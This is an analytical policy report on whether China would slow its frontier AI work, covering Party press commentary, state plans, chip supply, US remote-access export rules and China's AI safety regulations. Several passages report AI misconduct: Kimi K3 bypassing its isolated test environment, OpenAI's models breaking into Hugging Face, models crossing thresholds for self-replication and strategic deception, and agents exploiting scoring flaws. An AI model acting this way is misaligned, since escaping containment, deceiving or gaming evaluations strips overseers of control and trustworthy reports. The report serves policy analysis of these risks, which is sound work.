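Scientists have gone further than Party theorists. On 20 November Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed four limits on AI agents, which Guangming Online reported in *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). Under these limits, an AI may improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and it may make plans but not rewrite its ultimate goals. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and an agent that puts its goal above its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle. His rule on self-improvement would keep a person in the loop that could drive an intelligence explosion, but would slow that loop only as much as the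 person did.

The clearest call in the Party press to slow down came earlier, in January 2026, when Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to risk leading humanity into an irrecoverable disaster. Peng and Zeng were both discussing superintelligence, and both directed much of their criticism abroad. Peng said developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, and Zeng said countries with advanced technology had a greater duty not to develop superintelligence blindly. A month later China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. So Party editors will print an argument for slowing down when it comes from a named scientist. Ten months later Qing Yuan described the danger in similar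 terms in a more authoritative journal but did not call for slowing down.

### What senior officials fear

Officials who call AI dangerous may mean different dangers, which call for different responses. Fear of losing control of AI gives Beijing a reason to restrain its own developers. Fear of American models is a reason to build better defences, probably with better Chinese models. Fear of political instability is a reason to tighten control over what the public can use and say, which need not slow research, and fear of falling behind is a reason to speed up.

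Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026 calling for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. Reuters reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the advanced American models that could seriously endanger the computer networks that China's essential services depend on. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) emphasises his warning that AI could be an immediate danger to the Party's hold on power and to political stability. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing, unlike Silicon Valley, worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart.

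The warnings attributed to Chen therefore concern foreign models and political instability. They matter more coming from him than from a scholar because he runs a ministry that can act on them. Neither danger gives China a reason to hold back its own frontier models. A sudden American advance would increase the danger from foreign models, since the next American model would presumably be better at finding weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Chinese restraint would not protect those networks. Chen would have reason to welcome an American slowdown without offering a Chinese one.

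Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, came closer to urging restraint at Davos in January 2025. He compared AI to a car whose driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "grey rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He is the only official discussed here whose warning centres on the race itself. But he was speaking to foreign business and political leaders, and in his comparison good brakes let the driver go faster. He did not say that China would slow down first, or at what point.

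Yin Hejun's emphasis as minister of science and technology was the opposite. In an essay for *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the cyberspace regulator oversees, he argued for improving AI governance on the principle that "development is the greatest security". He called AI the largest variable in the reshaping of national competitiveness and a new focus of rivalry between great powers, and he warned against suppressing innovation through poor governance. He favoured ethical rules and praised Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, but Concordia AI, which summarised the essay, found little in it about the safety of frontier models. Yin sees the danger as falling behind, and on that view news of an American breakthrough would make slower development look unsafe.

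Yin wrote his essay before the Hugging Face break-in and the *Qiushi* article, and he may have changed his mind since. His ministry's view still matters because the ministry is the leadership's scientific adviser.

### From a permitted idea to a decision

*Qiushi*'s editors would not have printed the sentence on human survival if the leadership considered the idea unacceptable. An official who wants to raise existential risk in an internal meeting can now cite the Party's own theory journal instead of relying on foreign scientists. That could matter in a crisis, when leaders tend to choose among ideas their advisers already know. The sentence is also strong evidence that people near the top of the Party have heard of the problem.

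The article is not evidence that the Politburo has debated the danger, let alone decided to give up an advantage because of it. If it had made that decision, the warning about survival would probably appear in a Central Committee document or a Politburo readout, and officials would begin to repeat it in fixed wording, as they do with Xi's phrases. Ministries would probably also receive instructions on which systems were too dangerous to build or release.

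There was little sign of this two weeks later, when the *People's Daily* printed *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) on 1 December, by Zhang Hongshi, the Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. The article is only a weak test, because the phrase had had little time to spread and Zhang is a provincial official. Zhang quotes Xi on human control and lists system loss of control (系统失控) and malicious misuse as sources of public safety and ethical problems, but does not mention human survival. For high-risk systems, Zhang recommends close monitoring, audit trails, a human backstop and controls on market entry, and asks that safety measures develop in step with the technology.

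## Plans, money, chips and companies

Publishing an essay on existential risk in the Party press commits officials to little. Plans and budgets bind them more tightly, because ministries must report on their targets and a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. China's national plans have used the Chinese term for AGI since 2017, but they set no date for achieving it. The AI Plus targets for 2027 and 2030 are about the use of AI, and the current Five-Year Plan's most forceful instructions are about chips and other core technologies. Several Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI or superintelligence, but all of them depend on a limited supply of advanced chips, which Washington tightened again in November 2026.

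### AGI in state plans, 2017 to 2025

Under the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, China was to draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion.

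AGI appeared only as a research topic. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes a phrase about "mathematical models and theory" for 通用人工智能 and concludes that general intelligence was already a core research target. But in 2017 that term could equally mean general-purpose AI, and the article later says that policy in those years stopped short of naming AGI.

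Local governments took up the term AGI more eagerly. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with Peking and Tsinghua Universities as partners. In May 2023 Beijing issued measures to pool computing power from several clouds, open up training data, fund research on large models and "explore new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. In April 2025 Shanghai listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of AGI.

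Poorer provinces also held contests. A "general AI" competition in Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui attracted more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they set up in the province. Both contests were for useful applications rather than progress toward a machine that matches people across most intellectual work.

Even BIGAI, the state's flagship institute, has its own idea of AGI. In an interview excerpted in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, its director, Zhu Songchun, dismissed most company talk of AGI as a way to raise funds. BIGAI's AI agent, Tong Tong, began as a simulated infant with toys on a desktop, and now does chores in a simulated apartment and follows clues around a simulated town. Counting all Chinese public spending on "AGI" as part of a race with OpenAI would therefore overestimate China's effort at the frontier.

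The State Council's opinions on AI Plus, issued in August 2025, set targets for the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Officials could meet the adoption targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

Jamestown nonetheless argues that the AI Plus opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. AI Safety in China's newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) casts doubt on this. It describes the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 as the first major national document to use the term AGI since a brief Politburo mention in 2023, which implies that the opinions do not use it. Jamestown argues more persuasively that frontier research and wide deployment support each other, since deployment brings growth and revenue, but the two also compete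 for chips when supply is short.

### The sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. As Webster and Loke point out, it is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular and the United States began restricting advanced chips.

The sentence on AGI is in chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), in a section on models and algorithms. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and ends with the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the clause as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full English translation, has "actively exploring pathways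 towards general AI", but the Chinese clause has no word for "actively".

The clause has some importance because it appears in a document of the highest rank, which any ministry or province that wants money for AGI research can now cite. Xinhua's English wording also suggests that the state news agency is content for foreigners to read the term in its strong sense.

It is still one clause in a plan of 62 chapters. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counts more than 50 in the draft. The clause has no budget, deadline or responsible agency. Its verb, 探索 ("explore"), is weak, and the drafters also use it for trying out spring and autumn school holidays. The wording was not new either, since it is close to Beijing's 2023 city measures. AI Safety in China calls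 the framing deliberately cautious, with no near-term timeline or commitment to a single technical route.

The plan's one firmer reference to general intelligence is in a box on brain science, where the drafters call for building (构建) brain-inspired general intelligence systems (类脑通用智能系统). This points towards neuroscience rather than ever larger language models.

The drafters use their strongest language for goals other than AGI. Like Xi in January, they call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents these measures as support for China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology, but in the original Chinese sentence they would help AI only indirectly, through chips and software. The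 drafters also want China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications, a phrase they don't use for AGI.

The plan therefore shows that AGI is an accepted national research goal. It is poor evidence of a crash programme, although a government running one might leave it out of a public plan.

### Money and public computing

China's largest state fund in this field is for chips. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest over many years. A separate national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

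Companies spend more on AI infrastructure itself. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025. American companies spend far more. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. Even Meta, the smallest spender of the four, could spend about six times as much as ByteDance.

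These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, but no plausible correction would close it. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the purchase appears in the data centre owner's accounts. Chinese developers have also built competitive models at much lower cost.

Beijing could find more money if it wanted to. The Five-Year Plan puts China's total spending on research and development at 2.8% of a GDP of more than 140 trillion yuan, or about 3.9 trillion yuan a year. ByteDance's capital budget for 2026 equals roughly 4% of that amount.

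The plan is more cautious about giant public computing projects. It calls for clusters of data centres at national hubs, cheaper computing for small companies, and a network that monitors computing power across the country and assigns it where it is needed. But it calls only for studies of whether to build ultra-large AI clusters (论证建设), which American companies were already building. A government in a hurry to train the world's best model would probably have ordered their construction. A chapter on investment also warns against building too far ahead of demand.

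### How chips limit training

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) it uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments it learns from. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per fragment and learns from 30 trillion fragments needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. The run would take about seven and a half weeks on 10,000 H100s and almost two years on 760, by which time the model would be out of date.

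Besides the final training run, AI labs need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, to train models further by trial and error, and to serve customers. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs devoted huge amounts to research on the next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at no more than 20%.

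Chinese developers work around the shortage partly through better design. In November 2026, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

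They also use distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This saves much of the cost of discovering good answers but requires access to the better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not, partly because of these defences, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources.

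Distillation would help little if progress suddenly accelerated inside American laboratories, because Chinese companies cannot train on the answers of an unreleased model.

### The American rule of 19 November 2026

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power in foreign data centres. A new US rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, restricts this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

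According to Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

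"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, which would take almost two years to complete the training run described above. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same rating, so even that comparatively cheap run would have used 2.7 times the limit.

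Other provisions close loopholes. Data centres that share work through a network count as one. A data centre that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the limit. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

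The rule still leaves Chinese companies some room. They can keep the chips they already have at home, rent below the limit, or split their work between unconnected sites, which works better for customer service than for training a single large model. Washington can grant licences, and it is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Enforcement will also depend on what exporters know about their customers' customers.

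Early evidence suggests that the rule matters. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The new restrictions could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027. The newspaper reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% in November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic about the combined effect of the rule and the crackdown on distillation.

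According to anonymous sources, Moonshot estimates that losing access to the chips it rents abroad would, at worst, double the wait for its next model. This is indirect evidence that Huawei and other domestic suppliers could not readily replace those chips. Xi's call for self-reliance addresses this problem, but new chip factories take years to build.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones in the same way, using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This supports Premier Li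 Qiang's boast in March that Chinese models lead the world's open-source ecosystem.

Other measures give slightly larger gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months on an index of general ability from Epoch AI, a research group. It also finds a gap of about 4.4 months when models are compared by the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the area that worries Chen Yixin's ministry most.

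If American AI progress accelerated, Chinese leaders could face a much more capable rival even if China's lag in months stayed the same. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and China stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be 2^4.4, or about 21.

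Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that benchmarks go out of date, so no single set can measure the gap over several years. They note that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. By contrast, they find that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

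All these comparisons are between open and closed models, which correspond only roughly to China and the United States. A closed Chinese model could be better than Kimi. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and automated research would produce its first gains inside those companies. Chinese officials who relied on the gap between public models would therefore notice an American acceleration late.

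### What Chinese developers say and do about AGI

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu has gone further, aiming for "fully self-training" AI. If that means a model that can produce its own successor without people, Zhipu is aiming for recursive self-improvement.

Jamestown is too quick to cite Wu as evidence that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Geopolitechs points out that such remarks often reflect an executive's personal view and that a Chinese company may have no agreed definition of AGI. Wu was also selling cloud services, and a grand goal helps attract customers and staff. Still, Alibaba has backed its goal with a large capital budget, which makes it more credible.

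Officials have heard about self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke about it in March 2026 to a room full of senior policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. She said that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that her field could already see a practical path to it. The remarks Chow quotes are about opportunity. Three months later, Anthropic said it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement and called for the option of a temporary global pause because of the risk of losing control.

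Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at the January conference in Beijing that AI self-improvement had already begun but was happening gradually. His evidence was that Anthropic's coding tool was writing most of its own code. An adviser who shared his view would be less likely to tell the Politburo that one American breakthrough had settled the race.

Some Chinese systems already automate parts of AI research. In March 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development. ASI-Evolve, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents to propose and test model designs, training data and learning algorithms. Testing each proposal takes computing power, so the chip shortage that slows ordinary training also slows self-improvement by limiting how many proposals a laboratory can test.

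None of these developers has publicly offered to stop at a particular level of ability. Their pursuit of self-improvement is evidence that Chinese companies would follow an American lead if they could, but not that Beijing would push them to.

### Whether the state could speed them up

The state shapes the conditions these companies work in more than their daily research. As Jamestown describes it, the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. Jamestown also sees private investors following Party guidance, and cites the investment firm Shanda, which recruited a Tsinghua professor to build a rival to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's success was reason enough for an investor to do that without such guidance.

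The Five-Year Plan treats companies as the main decision-makers in innovation. It promises companies that lead national projects more say over technical routes, partners and money. It also favours methods that don't pick a winner in advance, such as "horse racing" (赛马), in which several teams work on the same problem. These arrangements suit a government that wants many capable companies better than one that has decided to put all its resources into a single model.

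Beijing could change some of this quickly. The plan provides for a special mechanism to assign skilled people to major tasks, and the national computing network should make it easier to find and redirect spare chips. Officials could order Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI to share data and methods, or give all three companies' chips to one laboratory. If each company had the same number of chips, that laboratory could finish a given training run in about a third of the time.

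The other two companies would have to stop their own research, and their customers would lose services while AI Plus requires officials to spread AI more widely. Scattered chips of different makes also work poorly together in a single run. The gain would not last, because the transfer would not increase the country's total computing power, and money and orders cannot produce a large new supply of advanced chips within months.

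Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both industry's constraints and Beijing's policy. During an American acceleration, outsiders will find it hard to tell these causes apart. If Moonshot takes a year to release its next model because it lacks chips, the delay will look much like caution, and Chinese diplomats could describe it that way.

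## China's domestic AI safety rules

Chinese regulators have published powers over AI services for the public, and can keep a chatbot off the market. They have very few such powers over a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratory, where automated AI research would begin. If regulators had to cite a published rule whenever they delayed a model, outsiders could tell a deliberate pause from a shortage of chips.

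Much of what foreigners call Chinese AI regulation is non-binding guidance. The binding requirements are in the legislature's laws and the ministries' formal rules. Officials often turn policy opinions, technical frameworks and company pledges into rules later, but until then these are not binding.

### Registration before public release

China comes closest to licensing AI models in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers public chatbots, and companies register before they launch.

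Under the technical standard for the test, the company puts at least 1,000 questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the risks in the standard concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The test measures whether answers are acceptable, so a model capable of doing AI research could pass easily. The CAC's recent attention to cyberattacks and loss of control may make the process harder for frontier models.

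The CAC can delay a launch by not completing the registration, and under Article 21 it can order a company to suspend a service in serious cases. Its Shanghai office ran special enforcement campaigns among generative AI companies in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, an update from the law firm Bird & Bird. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a wider "willingness to slow model releases" in Beijing. Schaefer's explanation is that the race is long and its outcome depends on whose technology the developing world uses and whose industries profit most from AI. On that view a delay of a few months matters little, but Chinese leaders might stop believing this if American progress suddenly accelerated.

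Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. The Measures affect training only indirectly, by requiring providers to use lawful data and respect copyright and personal information. They do not limit computing power or model capabilities. A developer could therefore train a powerful model and use it to write code and run experiments without registering with the CAC until it wanted to launch the model publicly. It is less clear whether the Measures cover the release of open-weight models, since a downloadable file is not obviously a service.

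### The amended Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment effective 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the state promises in Article 20 to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* also mentions stronger ethical oversight and risk monitoring. These are tasks for the state, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new legal requirements in them.

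The amendments also raise the maximum fine for failing to protect a network to 10 million yuan ($1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for other operators. Even the higher fine is about one sixteen-thousandth of ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026. The law covers the construction, operation, maintenance and use of networks (Article 2, CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). An AI laboratory must therefore protect its network from intruders, but the law does not regulate how capable the models on that network may become.

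Companies must also report cybersecurity incidents. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a serious incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours. But an incident means harm to a network, its data or the services that run on it, so an alarming result in a laboratory test would not count.

### Rules on agents and research ethics

In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Reuters, in The Straits Times, reported that the opinions "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, which fits better because the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's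 first policy framework for AI agents* contains no penalties and many of its items begin with verbs such as "explore" and "encourage".

The three agencies want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They reserve registration, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors and key industries, and leave lower-risk uses such as office work mostly to self-assessment. A coding agent inside an AI company would probably count as a lower-risk use. The agencies also call for agents that can handle software development, a large part of AI research, from analysing requirements to testing.

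Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find loss-of-control scenarios unrealistic. They argue that people can always restrict an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or shut it down. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which weakened this argument.

TC260, the CAC's main standards committee for AI, has also published a 90-page report on agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report is mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks, but includes some measures to limit autonomy and let people intervene. TC260's security guidelines of 1 July 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *China* records, are for organisations that deploy or use agents. Beijing has been much stricter about AI companions, banning virtual partners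 for minors.

One set of binding rules does apply to research. Under the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas must appoint their own review committee, which approves projects in advance, checks on them later, and can suspend or end them. Outside experts must carry out a second review of some projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise the public and on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A model that does AI research doesn't clearly fit either category. New rules in July 2026 also covered AI ethics. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees them as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed requirements.

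### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 set out its view of loss of control in a series of non-binding frameworks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. The framework describes a risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". It offers no remedy specific to this risk. For ethical risks, it recommends filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, along with emergency controls for AI in key sectors.

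Another of their proposals could have affected frontier developers much more. They wanted the government to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and to require safeguards from the design stage onwards. They did not specify the threshold, and none of the binding rules described above contains one. The CAC moved faster on labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that some labelling standards were final and in effect within about a year of the first framework.

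Version 2.0, from September 2025, is more explicit. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage from it in English, which says that "sudden, beyond-expectation" leaps in intelligence cannot be excluded and that AI might then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. This resembles an intelligence explosion, but the passage does not mention AI systems doing AI research as a cause.

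The drafters also added a principle on preventing loss of control. In an appendix, they call for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer note that the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures stop a system that is already running, so a laboratory would still need another rule for when to stop training a more capable one.

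Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An unreleased research model would score high on intelligence and low on scale of use, so its grade would depend on how regulators combined the factors.

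Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese officials and developers, partly because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, but they think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported shortly before the autumn talks with Washington.

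### Emergency plans

China's national emergency plan, which organises the state's response to disasters, accidents, epidemics and public security incidents, has covered AI safety since February 2025. Detailed procedures for a loss of control over AI are less developed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that earlier work on detecting, escalating and containing such an event was designed for Western institutions, not China's emergency system. According to Concordia AI, a Chinese standard for AI emergency response barely mentions frontier risks.

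Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the danger of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considers it unlikely soon. If the leadership accepts that ranking, the United States could make a rapid advance before China's safety procedures are ready.

### Company pledges and the Shanghai framework

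Z.AI made the strongest pledge of any Chinese developer when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell when Z.AI's promise to stop would apply.

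In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of domestic AI safety commitments. They promised to have safety teams, run adversarial tests before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and research frontier safety, but they did not commit to stopping at any level of capability.

The clearest Chinese rule for when to stop is in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. A developer whose model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Crossing a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, means suspending development, deployment or both. The risks covered include uncontrolled AI research and development, so this is the only Chinese document discussed here that provides for halting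 development over an ability that could set off an intelligence explosion. The framework is voluntary, and neither organisation can impose it on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Staff at the developer Z.AI have since taken part in similar work. Three of them wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with five people from Concordia AI. Their participation does not bind Z.AI as a company.

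### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign governments looking for a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. CnAISDA represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes.

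CnAISDA has no legal power to demand access to a model, order a test, require reports or delay a release. Its members can evaluate models themselves, but a developer could refuse them access to an unreleased one. Its diplomatic role may also shrink. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that the organisation now called WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, and that the CAC would keep control of domestic rules.

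### What laboratories test and publish

Research institutes publish most of China's frontier safety tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed yellow lines for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed the one for persuasion. The results date from July 2025, and both Chinese and American models have become much more capable since.

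*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides another set of frontier risk tests. The team includes Zeng Yi, who argued in the *People's Daily* for slowing down, and none of its members lists a major model developer as an employer. Institutes like theirs can test a published model as thoroughly as they like, but they generally see it only after its developer has finished it.

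Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform for frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said its risk indices had risen severalfold. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

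Developers publish less. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included tests of harmful answers and of users' attempts to get around safeguards. Several companies did more in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's newsletters from September and October report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek worked to stop agents from exploiting flaws in how developers score them. The staged release is the most relevant to whether China would hold back, because a company that delays access loses time and customers, but it comes after training is complete.

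One of the most important findings about a Chinese model came from outside China. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed its isolated test environment, according to The Straits Times. The institute could test Kimi because Moonshot had released it. Outsiders have no comparable way to examine a model that a Chinese company has not released.

### If a laboratory's model could do its own research

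Suppose a Chinese company finds that its unreleased model can do most of the company's AI research. The company has not offered the model to customers, and nothing has gone wrong. The following rules might require it to tell someone.

| Rule | Duty to report the discovery? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI measures | No | A launch to the public in mainland China |
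| Cybersecurity incident rules | No | Serious harm to a network, as in an escape |
| 2023 ethics review measures | Perhaps, to the review committee | A finding that the work is ethically sensitive |
| 2026 opinions on agents | No | Use in a sensitive sector, if regulators require registration there |
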